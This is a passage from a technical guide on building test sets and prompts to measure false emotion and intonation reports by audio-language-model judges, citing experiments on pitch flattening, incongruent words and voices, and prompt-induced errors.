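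2. Replace every pitch value with the clip's median. The median is safer than the mean because trackers sometimes report double or half the true pitch, and a few such errors hardly move it.
3. Resynthesize the clip. A common method, PSOLA, cuts the voiced sound into short overlapping pieces, one for each pulse of the vocal folds. As *Techniques and Challenges in Speech Synthesis* (2017) explains, moving the pieces closer together raises the pitch and moving them apart lowers it. Equal spacing makes it constant.
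4. Even out the loudness by raising quiet stretches of speech and lowering loud ones toward the clip's average level, leaving pauses alone. Moffat and colleagues also left loudness until last.
5. Measure the new clip, since the output may not have the pitch that the software was told to produce.

Each stage can leave audible traces. PSOLA has no special handling for unvoiced sounds such as "s", which have no pulses to space out. Its artifacts are more noticeable where the pitch has moved further, according to *Context-Aware Prosody Correction for Text-Based Speech Editing* (2021), so they will stand out more in a lively recording than in a calm one. Leveling the loudness can make breaths very loud and amplify noise in short silences. Neural networks can clean up the sound, but they may also undo part of the edit. *dots.tts.edit* (2026) reports that neural resynthesis weakened its pitch shifts,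 and compensates by making each shift 1.6 times the intended size.

Even a cleanly flattened clip may not sound neutral, because natural neutral speech has pitch movement, and without it a speaker can sound bored, sad or robotic. A judge that reports boredom in a flattened clip may therefore be right. Li and colleagues found that listeners rated flat, loud clips as more sarcastic than flat, soft ones, and some described slow, flat, loud clips as angry.

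Flattening the pitch can also leave the original emotion in place, because it doesn't change voice quality or timing. Moffat and colleagues played natural and altered versions of angry, happy, sad and unemotional sentences to 40 people. Equalizing loudness and speaking rate lowered the share of correct answers by 5 percentage points. When the researchers flattened the pitch instead, the share was a further 38 points lower. Listeners mostly heard the flattened happy and sad sentences as unemotional, but they still recognized anger more often than chance. This was probably mostly because the angry recordings were much louder than the rest, though a strained voice may also have helped. Listeners could choose only among the four deliveries, so we can't tell from this experiment how many would have called the flattened voices bored or robotic.

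In the same study, the researchers moved the pitch of all the sentences to 217 Hz, the average over the four deliveries. The speaker's unemotional voice averaged 167 Hz, so her unemotional sentences rose by about 4.5 semitones. Using each clip's own median pitch avoids this shift.

Clips with flattened pitch and loudness need their own listening panel, with "bored" and "robotic" among the response options. Each clip also needs a comparison version that is resynthesized the same way but keeps its original pitch and loudness. If a judge reports sadness in both versions, the processing may be responsible. If it reports sadness only in the flattened version, the lack of variation in pitch or loudness is the more likely cause.

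### Separating prosody from words

Flattening can also show how much a model depends on prosody. In *The Role of Prosody in Spoken Question Answering*, Chi, de Seyssel and Schluter (2025) used it on a task in which a model receives a spoken question and passage and marks the part of the passage that contains the answer. They made two altered versions of a set of natural recordings. For one, they flattened pitch and loudness to each utterance's average and kept the words and rhythm. For the other, they filtered out everything above 300 Hz, which preserves the melody and rhythm of speech but obscures most of the words.

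One model was trained on each version, and each model was tested on all three. The scores measure how well the marked stretch overlaps with the correct one, where 100 is a perfect match. On meaningless noise, the best score was 6.0.

| Training recordings | Tested on natural speech | Tested on flattened speech | Tested on filtered speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 36.0 | 30.0 | 10.6 |
| Flattened | 29.3 | 33.4 | 8.2 |
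| Filtered | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.3 |

Prosody alone helped somewhat. The model trained and tested on filtered speech scored 18.3, well above the result for noise. But when words were available, the models relied mainly on them. Training and testing on flattened instead of natural speech lowered the score by less than 3 points. When Chi and colleagues added small amounts of natural and flattened speech to the filtered training set, the model quickly learned to use the words.

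A speech recognizer trained on filtered recordings had a word error rate of 57.5 percent at the 300 Hz cutoff, so the filter did not remove all the words. The remaining words are unlikely to explain the whole result, because lowering the cutoff from 400 to 200 Hz raised the recognizer's error rate from 49 to 80 percent but made no significant difference to the question-answering score.

These were small models trained to find facts such as names and dates, for which words are the best evidence, so the experiment tells us little about whether an audio judge ignores emotion in a voice. It tells us more about the effect of unfamiliar sound. The model trained on natural speech lost 6 points on flattened speech, but the model trained on flattened speech also lost 4 points on natural speech, even though natural speech contains more information. Part of each loss probably came from the change in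 sound itself, and a judge that has rarely encountered flattened speech may make errors for the same reason.

It is also useful to flatten pitch and loudness in separate copies. *Yeah, Un, Oh* (2024) did this with a model that predicts when a listener will say something like "yeah", and reports that performance dropped more when loudness was flattened than when pitch was. A single copy with both changes would not have shown this difference.

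### Clips with a known intonation

A clip can be emotionally neutral and still have clear intonation, such as the drop in pitch at the end of an ordinary statement. To test reports like "the voice rises on the last word", the tester needs clips whose pitch movement is known.

One method is to edit the pitch track of a neutral recording. In a recording of "The keys are on the table", for example, the last word might start at 180 Hz. The tester makes one version in which the pitch rises in a straight line by 6 semitones over that word, one in which it falls by 6, and one in which it stays at 180 Hz, then resynthesizes all three. A shift of *s* semitones multiplies the pitch by 2^(s/12), so the rise ends at 255 Hz and the fall at 127 Hz. The words, speaker and timing stay the same, and only the final pitch movement differs.

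Some synthesizers can produce the pitch movement directly. *ProsodyFM* (2024) gave its system a level, rising or falling pitch shape for the last word of a phrase, and in the paper's example the synthesized pitch followed that shape. With either method, the tester should measure the pitch in the finished clip. If neural resynthesis weakens pitch shifts as much as it did for *dots.tts.edit*, a requested rise of 6 semitones would come out at less than 4.

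The question also has to be about the shape of the pitch, not its suitability. In *Beyond Naturalness*, Bamgbose, Shah and colleagues (2026) altered the pitch curves of synthetic sentences and asked three linguists whether the intonation suited each one. Their agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.469 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance), compared with 0.821 for whether a word was stressed on the right syllable. The researchers also tested four audio judges, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, with several prompts. No judge's scores had a statistically significant positive correlation with the linguists' verdicts on intonation.

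The pitch curve shows whether a recording contains a rise, even when listeners disagree about whether the rise suits the sentence. If a judge reports a rise in the version that stays at 180 Hz, the report is false. A few listeners should still confirm that the rising and falling versions sound different, because a pitch change that people cannot hear is a poor test of a judge.

### A specification for 100 neutral clips

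The following plan combines the checks for natural and synthetic neutral speech. Its numerical limits are starting values for a pilot, not established norms.

| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Final set | 60 new recordings, 20 clips from CREMA-D and 20 synthetic clips, each two to five seconds long |
| Speakers | 30 people for the new recordings, aged 18 to 80 and with several accents; 20 CREMA-D actors; 8 synthetic voices |
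| Words | Everyday statements that suggest no emotion |
| Baseline | At least ten neutral sentences from every speaker or synthetic voice |
| Pitch variation | Standard deviation in semitones within 30 percent of the speaker's median |
| Loudness range | Within 4 dB of the speaker's median |
| Speaking rate | Within 15 percent of the speaker's median |
| Specialist classifier | Record its verdict and its known error rate; replay flagged clips, but do not reject them automatically |
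| First panel | 20 listeners per clip, of whom at least 18 choose "no particular emotion" |
| Second panel | 10 new listeners per accepted clip, with no further rejections |

The tester starts the listening stage with 200 clips that have passed measurement, in the same proportions as the final set. The first panel gives 4,000 answers, which takes 100 people if each hears 40 of the clips. Each person also hears ten expressive clips, some of them mild, to check that they are paying attention and can recognize emotion.

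Requiring 18 of 20 listeners to choose "no particular emotion" is strict but workable. If each listener has a 10 percent chance of choosing something else, a clip passes about 68 percent of the time, so 200 such clips would yield around 135. If each listener's chance is 30 percent, a clip passes only 4 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent if the rule were nine of ten listeners. If more clips pass than are needed, the tester should choose among them at random within each source, because taking the clips with the best scores would make the set unusually easy.

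The second panel supplies the baseline false-alarm rate. To collect ten answers for each of 100 clips, 25 people can each hear 40 clips. Suppose they name an emotion in 80 of the 1,000 answers, a false-alarm rate of 8 percent. If a judge given the same question and options names an emotion for 30 of the 100 clips, its rate is 30 percent, 22 percentage points higher than the panel's.

The tester should also calculate the baseline separately for each group of speakers. If the second panel reports sadness in 15 percent of its answers about speakers over 70 and 4 percent of its answers about everyone else, a judge with the same pattern is reproducing a human tendency. That may still be a reason not to use the judge on older callers, but it is a different fault from reporting sadness that people do not hear.

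## Pairing neutral voices with emotional words

The 100 neutral clips in the plan above combine neutral voices with neutral words, so a judge that uses only the transcript can pass, as with the train timetable. To catch such a judge, the tester also needs incongruent clips, in which a neutral voice speaks emotional words.

### When the words supply the answer

LISTEN, a benchmark of 7,939 multiple-choice questions, shows how misleading neutral words can be. In *Do Audio LLMs Really LISTEN, or Just Transcribe?*, Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025) used it to test five audio language models and one text-only model. In the benchmark's largest part, actors speak neutral sentences, such as "Kids are talking by the door", in voices that range from neutral to angry or afraid. The audio models had to name the emotion from the recording, the transcript or both.

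Gemini 2.5 Pro did best from the recording alone, but got only 34.9 percent right. It labeled 88 percent of the neutral voices "neutral", but also gave that label to 43 percent of the angry voices, 54 percent of the happy ones and 55 percent of the sad ones. Given only the transcripts of the neutral-voiced clips, it answered "neutral" for 98 percent of them, so on clips where both words and voice are neutral, it scored higher without the sound than with it.

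Scores on such clips can also rank judges in the wrong order. Baichuan-Omni-1.5 labeled 80 percent of the neutral voices correctly, and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 64 percent correctly. But Baichuan also called 69 percent of the angry voices neutral, compared with 32 percent for Gemini, so Baichuan's answers depended much less on whether the speaker was angry. When Chen and colleagues gave Gemini the transcript along with the recording, its score on neutral voices rose from 64 to 80 percent, but it also called 62 percent of the sad voices neutral, up from 44 percent, and its overall accuracy fell slightly.

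Chen and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on words. A general tendency to answer "neutral" probably contributes too, because the models often gave that answer even for laughs and sighs, which contain no words. Either way, a correct "neutral" answer is weak evidence that the judge detected a neutral voice.

A newer test shows the same pattern. For *VocalAffectBench*, Debaupte, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) wrote scripts to suit several emotions each, then collected 280 recordings of people performing them, 40 in each of seven ways, one of which was neutral. Six systems, including audio language models and commercial emotion-recognition services, labeled 76.2 percent of the neutral clips correctly on average. The middle column of the table below is calculated from the number of "neutral" answers each system gave. All figures are percentages.

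| System | Neutral voices called neutral | Emotional voices called neutral | Accuracy on all clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inworld | 97.5 | 62.5 | 28.6 |
| GPT-Realtime-2 | 87.5 | 66.7 | 27.9 |
| Hume | 85.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.0 | 30.4 | 44.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 65.0 | 37.9 | 37.9 |
| Voxtral Small | 47.5 | 15.4 | 34.3 |

The two systems with the highest scores on neutral voices have the lowest accuracy overall. Of the 761 "neutral" answers from all six systems, only 183 were for neutral clips.

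The first column doesn't give reliable false-alarm rates either. The models were prompted to base their answers on the voice "and wording", so a model that labeled a neutral clip sad because of its script was following instructions. A single reviewer checked each recording, and no panel of listeners supplied a human rate for comparison.

### Emotional words in a neutral voice

Corrêa and colleagues made the synthetic clips described in the previous section to separate the emotion in the words from the emotion in the voice. Some of the 104 sentences in their dataset, EMIS, name an emotion, some imply one through the situation, and the rest are neutral. Four voices and three synthesizers bring the total to 1,248 clips. They asked four audio language models to name the emotion in each voice and told them to ignore the meaning of the words.

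When a sentence named an emotion, the models' answers matched the words in 80 to 100 percent of clips, depending on the model and synthesizer, but matched the voice in only 25 to 29 percent. A judge that used only the transcript would match the voice about 25 percent of the time, because one of the four voices agrees with the words.

The researchers also calculated Cramér's V, which measures how strongly two sets of categories are associated:

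V = √[χ² / (n(k − 1))]

Here *n* is the number of answers and *k* is the number of categories (the smaller number, if the two sets differ in size). χ² measures how far the counts are from those expected if the two sets were unrelated. V is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect one. V was 0.65 between the models' answers and the emotion of the words, and 0.08 between their answers and the emotion of the voice.

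These results combine all four voices, but hallucinated perception is easiest to identify in the neutral one. The published percentages are enough to calculate a minimum for neutral voices in at least one case. They fit a total of 156 clips with explicit emotion words per synthesizer, which is 39 sentences in four voices, so 39 of the clips have a neutral voice. On the clips from the synthesizer F5-TTS, Audio Flamingo 3 matched the words 98.7 percent of the time, or in 154 of 156 clips. Even if both exceptions had neutral voices, the model still gave the emotion of the words for

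39 − (156 − 154) = 37

of the 39 neutral-voiced clips, or 95 percent.

This method is useful only when exceptions are rare. A model that matched the words in 80 percent of clips would have about 31 exceptions, and the minimum would fall to 8 of 39.

The public release, *Emotionally Incongruent Synthetic Speech Dataset (EMIS)* (2026), partly confirms this reconstruction. It contains the 1,248 recordings the design requires, and each file name gives the emotion of the words and of the voice, so anyone can count the clips in each combination. But it doesn't list the models' answers, so finding the exact rate for neutral voices would require running the models again.

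A more serious limitation is that some of the "neutral" voices may not have sounded neutral, since listeners recognized the intended emotion in only 39 to 62 percent of the synthetic clips (62 for F5-TTS). Even so, a model that reported the emotion of the words would have been right only if the voice happened to convey that same emotion. If every neutral voice had sounded sad, for example, "angry" and "happy" would still have been wrong answers. The problem would be greater if the synthesizer tended to read angry sentences angrily even when it was supposed to sound neutral, and the listening results don't rule that out.

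Models seem to rely on the words even when they aren't given a fixed list of labels. Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *DEAF*, played the EMIS clips to seven models and asked the open question "What is the emotional tone of the speaker's voice?" On the 936 clips in which words and voice disagree, Audio Flamingo 3 had the highest accuracy, at 14.6 percent. Gemini 3 Flash scored 2.7 percent and GPT-4o Audio 0.4 percent. In a separate run, 64.7 percent of GPT-4o Audio's answers gave the emotion of the words, and most of the rest were vague answers, refusals or a third emotion.

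Four people answered a multiple-choice version of the question for 100 of these clips. They were right 51.7 percent of the time overall and 69.4 percent of the time on clips where at least three agreed. The clips are evidently difficult, but people still did far better than any of the models. Choosing from a list may have helped them.

### From half a percent to 70

The clearest comparison between neutral and emotional words comes from a November 2026 test of newer models, *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026) worded each of 353 tasks, such as mathematics problems, in a neutral and a frustrated way. A synthesizer read each version in both a neutral and a frustrated voice, using the same speaker for all four clips of a task. Eight models then had to ignore the content and label the voice "neutral" or "frustrated".

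The researchers report the rates of "frustrated" answers directly for neutral words. For frustrated words, the rates follow from two averages that they also report. Let S_w be the average increase in "frustrated" answers when the words change from neutral to frustrated, and S_v the average increase when the voice changes. Then

rate(frustrated words, neutral voice) = S_w − S_v + rate(neutral words, frustrated voice)

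The table shows the percentage of clips that the model called frustrated. Adding S_w and S_v to the rate for neutral words in a neutral voice gives the rate for the remaining combination. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, this is 71 − 1.4 + 0.8, or about 70 percent.

| | Neutral words | Frustrated words |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral voice | 0.5 | about 70 |
| Frustrated voice | 0.8 | about 73 |

A test that used only neutral words would have measured a false-alarm rate of half a percent for this model. The other seven models labeled no more than 2.5 percent of neutral voices as frustrated when the words were neutral. When the words expressed frustration, the rate ranged from about 40 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni to about 75 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

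With neutral words, the models mistook neutral voices for frustrated ones less often than people did, because they hardly ever reported frustration. Ten listeners judged excerpts from 100 of the clips with neutral words. They called 25 percent of the neutral voices frustrated and recognized 56 percent of the frustrated voices. No model called more than 4 percent of the neutral voices frustrated or recognized more than 2 percent of the frustrated ones.

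The judges can detect some emotion in a voice. When Luo and colleagues played them strongly acted anger from RAVDESS, whose sentences are neutral, seven of the eight recognized it in 73 to 100 percent of clips. The synthetic frustration was much milder, and a judge may need strong vocal expression before it reports an emotion that the words don't suggest.

The listeners heard no clips with frustrated words, so they could not have noticed if the neutral voice sounded somewhat irritated when reading them. Such irritation is unlikely to explain a rate of 70 percent, because even a deliberately frustrated voice raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate by less than 1 percentage point with neutral words and by about 3 with frustrated ones.

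EMIS and the frustration test both use synthetic speech, but models also make more errors on human speech when the words and voice disagree. In *Incongruence-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal Speech Emotion Recognition in Audio Large Language Models*, Jing and Laban (2026) estimated how far words and voice disagreed in acted sentences, television dialogue and online monologues. They used a dictionary of emotional words for the transcript and a specialist model for the sound. In all three collections, the tested model made more errors on audio input as the disagreement increased. The analysis doesn't isolate neutral voices, and the researchers excluded neutral clips from the monologues, so it gives no false-alarm rate for neutral human speech.

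### A grid of voices and words

The tester needs neutral and expressive voices, each speaking both neutral and emotional words. The next table shows how four simple judges would answer the question "Does the speaker's voice express joy?"

| Judge | Neutral voice, neutral words | Neutral voice, joyful words | Joyful voice, neutral words | Joyful voice, joyful words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the voice | No | No | Yes | Yes |
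| Uses only the words | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Never reports joy | No | No | No | No |
| Always reports joy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Recordings of neutral words in a neutral voice identify only the judge that always reports joy. Adding joyful words in a joyful voice, as an ordinary test of emotion recognition would, also identifies the judge that never reports joy. A judge that uses only the words passes on both combinations but fails on the two in the middle columns, where words and voice disagree.

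Real judges usually fall between these extremes, so the tester should calculate the rate of "joy" answers for each combination and take two differences:

word effect = rate(neutral voice, joyful words) − rate(neutral voice, neutral words)

voice effect = rate(joyful voice, neutral words) − rate(neutral voice, neutral words)

A good judge has a small word effect and a large voice effect. In the frustration test, Gemini 3.8 Flash had a word effect of about 70 percentage points and a voice effect of 0.3.

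Each speaker records every sentence in both a neutral and an expressive voice, so any consistent difference in the judge's answers between the two versions must come from the sound. Sentences with neutral and emotional wording can still have the same length and structure, such as "We met the plumber on Sunday" and "We won the final on Sunday". The expressive recordings should include mild as well as strong performances, since a judge may detect only the strong ones.

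Testing with only a few sentences can give misleading results. *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026) played three models the same sentences in seven speaking styles. One model, Chroma, described "Go to hell!" as angry in every style, including a whisper and a laugh. For "Happy reading!", each model gave the same answer in all seven styles, although the phrase doesn't indicate how the speaker feels. But for a weather forecast, Qwen2.5-Omni's answers changed with the style. Twenty sentences per emotion would be a reasonable start.

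**Some test sentences should name an emotion and others should only imply it.** If all the joyful sentences contain the word "happy", the tester can't tell whether the judge responds to that word or to the situation. On the EMIS clips, Xiong and colleagues found that scores differed significantly between the two kinds of sentence for only three of seven models, though several models scored so low on both kinds that the scores had little room to differ. So sentences such as "I can't believe we won" may mislead a judge about as much as "I'm so happy".

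Saving a judge's answers, as well as whether each was marked correct, helps to avoid overestimating its sensitivity to the voice. Xiong and colleagues measured sensitivity by how often a model's mark changed between a clip in which words and voice agreed and one in which they didn't. GPT-4o Audio scored 94 percent on this measure for emotion, despite naming the voice's emotion correctly in less than 1 percent of conflicting clips. If a judge answers "happy" to a happy sentence spoken first in a happy voice and then in a sad one, its mark changes from correct to incorrect even though its answer stays the same, so the measure counts it as sensitive to the voice. The researchers acknowledge that the measure gives only an upper limit. Saved answers also show whether a false report names the emotion of the words. If a judge calls neutral voices sad regardless of the words, something other than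 the words is misleading it.

The tester can add clips in which an expressive voice contradicts emotional words, such as a joyful voice announcing a death. These clips can't provide a false-alarm rate, because the voice does carry emotion, but they can show that a judge responds to the voice at all. Bamgbose and colleagues included such mismatches among 46 synthetic clips and asked judges whether the tone suited the content. Gemini 3.5 Flash's verdicts correlated with those of linguists at 0.30 when it had only the recording, and at 0.46 when it also had the transcript. A judge that ignored the voice would be unlikely to reach these correlations. The question may have helped, since it asked the judge to compare the voice with the words.

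### Checking the emotional sentences with people

Emotional words make it harder to verify that a voice is neutral, because they influence human listeners as well as audio judges. Jing and Laban describe earlier experiments in which people could not fully ignore either the words or the voice when judging the other, although the voice often had more influence. If listeners say that "We won the final on Sunday" sounds joyful, they may be responding to the news instead of the voice.

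The tester can therefore check the voice without intelligible words before playing the full recording. The measurements from the previous section don't depend on meaning, so the same limits apply to emotional sentences. Listeners can also hear a copy filtered to obscure most of the words, like those Chi and colleagues made. The filter also removes much of the evidence about voice quality, so this check could miss a strained or breathy voice.

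A separate panel then hears the unfiltered clips in all four combinations and answers the same question as the judge. Suppose the panel reports joy in 6 percent of answers for neutral voices with neutral words and 18 percent for neutral voices with joyful words, while the judge's rates are 5 and 70 percent. The word effect is then 12 percentage points for the panel and 65 for the judge. Their rates are almost equal on neutral words, so the difference between them shows up only when the words are joyful.

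### The same test for intonation

Words can suggest an intonation as well as an emotion. In English, yes-or-no questions often end with a rise in pitch, so a judge might report a rise in "Are the keys on the table?" from the wording alone.

The tester can apply the pitch edits from the previous section to this question and to the matching statement:

| Words | Pitch falls on "table" | Pitch rises on "table" |
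|---|---|---|
| "The keys are on the table." | Wording and pitch agree | Wording suggests a fall |
| "Are the keys on the table?" | Wording suggests a rise | Wording and pitch agree |

The main control clip is the question with falling pitch. Its last word has the same pitch movement as the last word of the falling statement, and only the wording differs. If the judge reports a rise more often for the question than for the statement, the wording is the likely cause. Questions that begin with words such as "where" are less suitable because they often end with a fall anyway.

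The tester should ask whether the pitch rises or falls on the last word. "Is the speaker asking a question?" would not work, because the judge could correctly answer yes from the words alone.

As with emotion, a judge can avoid false alarms by giving the same answer every time. *Represented but Ignored* (Peng and Nuchged, 2026) tested four open models on 430 recordings in which speakers used the same or nearly the same words as a question and as a statement. DeSTA2.5-Audio labeled every clip a statement, so it would have scored perfectly on a test containing only statements. When Bamgbose and colleagues asked Gemini 3.5 Flash specifically about intonation and supplied the transcript, it gave all 80 clips the same verdict, although the linguists had found fault with half of them.

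Neither study tested sentences worded as questions but spoken with falling pitch. Their results show that some judges fail to use intonation, but they don't show how often a judge reports rising pitch when only the words suggest it.

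## How the question and the prompt produce false reports

An audio judge receives the tester's words as well as the speaker's, and either can suggest an emotion. If a question doesn't allow the answer "none", even a judge with perfect hearing must give a false answer about a neutral clip. If the prompt mentions warmth, the judge may report warmth for that reason alone. The table gives a poor and a better wording for five common types of question. An instruction to judge only the sound of the voice should come before each better wording.

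| Type of question | Poor wording | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| List of emotions | "Does the voice express anger, fear, joy or sadness?" | "Does the voice express anger, fear, joy, sadness or no particular emotion? If you can't tell, answer 'cannot tell'." |
| Assumed feature | "Which emotion is in the speaker's voice?" | "Does the voice express an emotion? Answer yes, no or cannot tell. If yes, name it." |
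| Rubric that names a style | "The speaker should sound warm. Score the voice from 1 to 5." | "Which word fits the voice best: warm, cold, tense, bored or none of these?" |
| Comparison | "Which clip sounds warmer, 1 or 2?" | "Does one clip sound warmer? Answer '1', '2' or 'no difference'. Then say whether each clip sounds warm at all." |
| Open description | "Describe the speaker's emotional delivery in vivid detail." | "Describe how the voice sounds. Mention only what you can hear. If the delivery is ordinary, say so." |

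Better wording removes only the errors that the question causes. Corrêa and colleagues told the models to consider only pitch, rhythm, loudness and timbre, and offered "neutral" as an answer, but the models still mostly reported the emotion of the words. Miller and colleagues warn that a judge whose accuracy depends heavily on such instructions shouldn't be trusted without them. The tester should therefore use the same prompt that the judge will have in practice.

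### Lists of emotions

If the list for a neutral clip has no neutral option, the false-alarm rate is 100 percent by construction. Adding one solves that problem, but the length of the list still matters. A judge that guessed at random among *k* options, one of them neutral, would have a false-alarm rate of

(k − 1) / k

Guessing would produce a false-alarm rate of 50 percent with the two labels that Luo and colleagues offered, 75 percent with the four from Corrêa and colleagues, and 86 percent with the seven from Debaupte and colleagues. False-alarm rates from lists of different lengths are therefore not directly comparable.

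Lists influence people too, which is why the listening panel gets the same one as the judge. *Superior Communication of Positive Emotions Through Nonverbal Vocalisations Compared to Speech Prosody* notes that a short list may inflate people's scores, because the options help them guess. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* found that people agreed less about the emotion in a face when they had to name it themselves than when they chose from a set. The researchers first corrected the scores for guessing:

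corrected score = (p − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

where *p* is the share of correct answers. For the 76.2 percent of neutral clips that the systems in *VocalAffectBench* labeled correctly, the corrected score would be 72.2 percent. But the formula assumes that guesses are spread evenly over the options, so it gives too much credit to a judge that says "neutral" whenever it is unsure.

Judges may also choose a wrong answer even when they can say that none is right. *AQUA-Bench* (Kuan and Lee, 2026) played models recordings of laughs, sighs, coughs and similar sounds and asked them to choose the right name from a list. It then removed the right name and added "None of the above", or replaced the names with unrelated words such as colors. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The last two columns count only the clips that the model first identified correctly.

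| Model | Right name listed | Right name removed | Unrelated options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.3 | 16.2 | 71.8 |
| GPT-4o audio | 88.9 | 29.4 | 87.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 92.2 | 7.2 | 87.1 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 84.4 | 0.0 | 3.0 |

Three of these models usually rejected a list of unrelated words, but all four tended to accept a wrong answer if it was the right type. An emotion is always the right type of answer to a question about a voice. Every model improved when Kuan and Lee explicitly told it to choose "None of the above" if no listed answer was right.

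None of these recordings was neutral speech, and the LISTEN results showed that judges often answer "neutral" when a list includes it. "No particular emotion" is therefore probably a better option than "none of the above", because it describes the voice instead of rejecting the list.

Testers can also create a false report after the judge has answered. Debaupte and colleagues converted the emotion labels of Hume, a commercial system, into their own seven. "Determination" became angry, "interest" became surprised and "contemplation" became sad, so a mild report about a neutral clip could turn into a strong one. The conversion could also hide a report, since "boredom" and "tiredness" became neutral. Saving the original labels lets testers check for both problems.

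A "cannot tell" option separates guesses from reports. One prompt in *Do Audio LLMs HEAR Pain?* (2026) asks whether a speaker is in pain and tells the model to choose the more likely option if it is uncertain. That is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but the answer "pain" could then mean anything from a clear perception to a random guess. The boundary between the two options also matters. "No pain" covers speakers who rated their pain from 0 to 3 out of 10, so a model that detected slight pain could be marked wrong.

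### Questions that assume a feature

Asking which emotion a speaker expressed implies that there is one. In LISTEN, Chen and colleagues asked what emotion the speaker conveyed through tone and included "neutral" among the answers. Gemini 2.5 Pro still recognized most of the neutral voices, so the wording did little harm when "neutral" was an option.

An open question does not remind the judge that a sound may be absent. Seth and colleagues found that Gemini 3 Pro accepted absent sounds far more often when the question assumed they were present. *MISHAP-Bench* suggests that such false premises cause fewer errors with speech than with other audio. When questions contained a false premise, Soi and colleagues found unsupported claims in 9.5 percent of Gemini 3.7 Flash's answers about speech, compared with 62.6 percent for everyday sounds and 73.6 percent for music.

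The researchers suggest that speech is easier because the model can check the premise against the words. For example, if a question wrongly claims that a speaker never mentions William, the model can find the name in the transcript. The words alone cannot rule out the premise of "Why does she sound so irritated?", and angry words would seem to support it. A false premise about a voice may therefore affect the model more like one about music, although *MISHAP-Bench* has no questions that would test this.

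The scoring has to allow the judge to reject the premise. Soi and colleagues compared human verdicts with the automatic scores of two earlier benchmarks, one of them *HalluAudio*. Hallucination rates were substantially higher under the automatic scoring than under the human verdicts, partly because it counted an answer as a hallucination if it corrected a misleading premise or admitted uncertainty. A judge that responds to "Why does she sound so irritated?" with "Her voice sounds neutral" has passed the test, even though it has not answered the question.

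### When the prompt contains an answer

A rubric for speaking style normally has to state the style the developer wants, as the prompt by Chiang and colleagues does, so the judge receives the desired answer along with the recording.

Yao, Lakshmikanthan and colleagues (2026), in *Hearing is Believing?*, measured how often a wrong answer in the prompt makes a model abandon a correct one. They first asked models multiple-choice questions about recordings. They then repeated the questions each model got right, with a wrong answer stated as fact in the instruction, for instance by telling the model to analyze "the provided audio about" the wrong thing. Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 46.1 percent of its correct answers about speech, music and everyday sounds. When asked only "Are you sure?", it changed 11.0 percent.

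On spoken arithmetic problems, where the model could calculate the answer itself, the same kind of false instruction changed only 2.2 percent of Gemini's correct answers. These questions don't isolate emotion, but Park and colleagues found a similar contrast when they compared emotion with language.

Their audit, from July 2026, used 240 of the RAVDESS clips. Each of six judges received the recording and a written description containing the transcript, phrases such as "mean pitch is high", and a deliberately wrong emotion label attributed to a specialist classifier. Some pipelines supply classifier labels on purpose. Park and colleagues ran a similar test with recordings in English, French, German and Japanese, in which they gave the judges the wrong language. The table shows the share of correct answers.

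| Judge | Emotion, audio only | Emotion, with wrong label | Language, audio only | Language, with wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.47 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GPT-Audio 1.5 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 0.35 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Voxtral Small | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.72 |

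When given the wrong emotion label, five judges named the emotion correctly in no more than 10 percent of clips, even though they had the audio. The four judges that could identify the language from the audio almost always rejected a wrong language label. Park and colleagues conclude that judges copy a label when they can't verify it from the sound.

The language result is weaker evidence for this than it appears, because the description included the transcript. Most of the judges identified the language almost perfectly from the transcript and speaker details without any audio, so they may have rejected the wrong label by reading rather than by listening.

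A second test avoids this problem. Park and colleagues gave the judges the recording and a wrong label, without the description, and put the label in one of four places in the prompt. The next table shows how often each judge repeated the wrong emotion, in percent. A judge choosing at random among the wrong answers would repeat it 14 percent of the time.

| Judge | Before the question | After the question | System instruction | Hint in the rubric |
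|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 68 | 63 | 85 | 58 |
| GPT-Audio 1.5 | 95 | 45 | 87 | 99 |
| Qwen3-Omni Instruct | 77 | 87 | 64 | 97 |
| Qwen3-Omni Thinking | 30 | 49 | 18 | 57 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 16 | 41 | 27 | 33 |
| Voxtral Small | 5 | 25 | 4 | 9 |

No label position prevented false reports in every judge. Moving the label from after the question to the rubric more than doubled GPT-Audio's rate of false reports but slightly lowered Gemini's. The rubric is also where a developer would naturally name the style they want.

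A judge that can identify the right answer from the audio usually doesn't repeat a wrong label, but not always. When the label named the wrong language, five of the judges repeated it no more often than chance. The exception was Audio Flamingo 3, which followed 89 percent of the wrong labels in the rubric, although it could identify the language of 99 percent of the recordings from the audio alone.

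These rates don't measure false alarms, where a wrong label leads a judge to report an emotion in a neutral voice, because only 30 of the 240 emotion clips were neutral. In most of the other clips, the judge replaced one emotion with another.

The tester can measure how the requested style affects scores on neutral clips by changing only that style in the rubric. Suppose a judge scores the same 100 clips for warmth twice, and the average is 3.6 when the rubric calls for a warm voice and 2.4 when it calls for a cold one. The recordings and the scale are identical, so the difference of 1.2 points comes from the rubric. If the difference is large, the tester can have the judge describe the voice without telling it the requested style, then compare the description with the instruction.

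### Comparisons without a tie

If a comparison prompt allows only "1" or "2", the judge must prefer one clip even when both are equally flat. Many prompts therefore allow a tie, including those in *AudioJudge* by Manakul and colleagues and the Gemini prompt in *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), but judges rarely choose a tie when they should.

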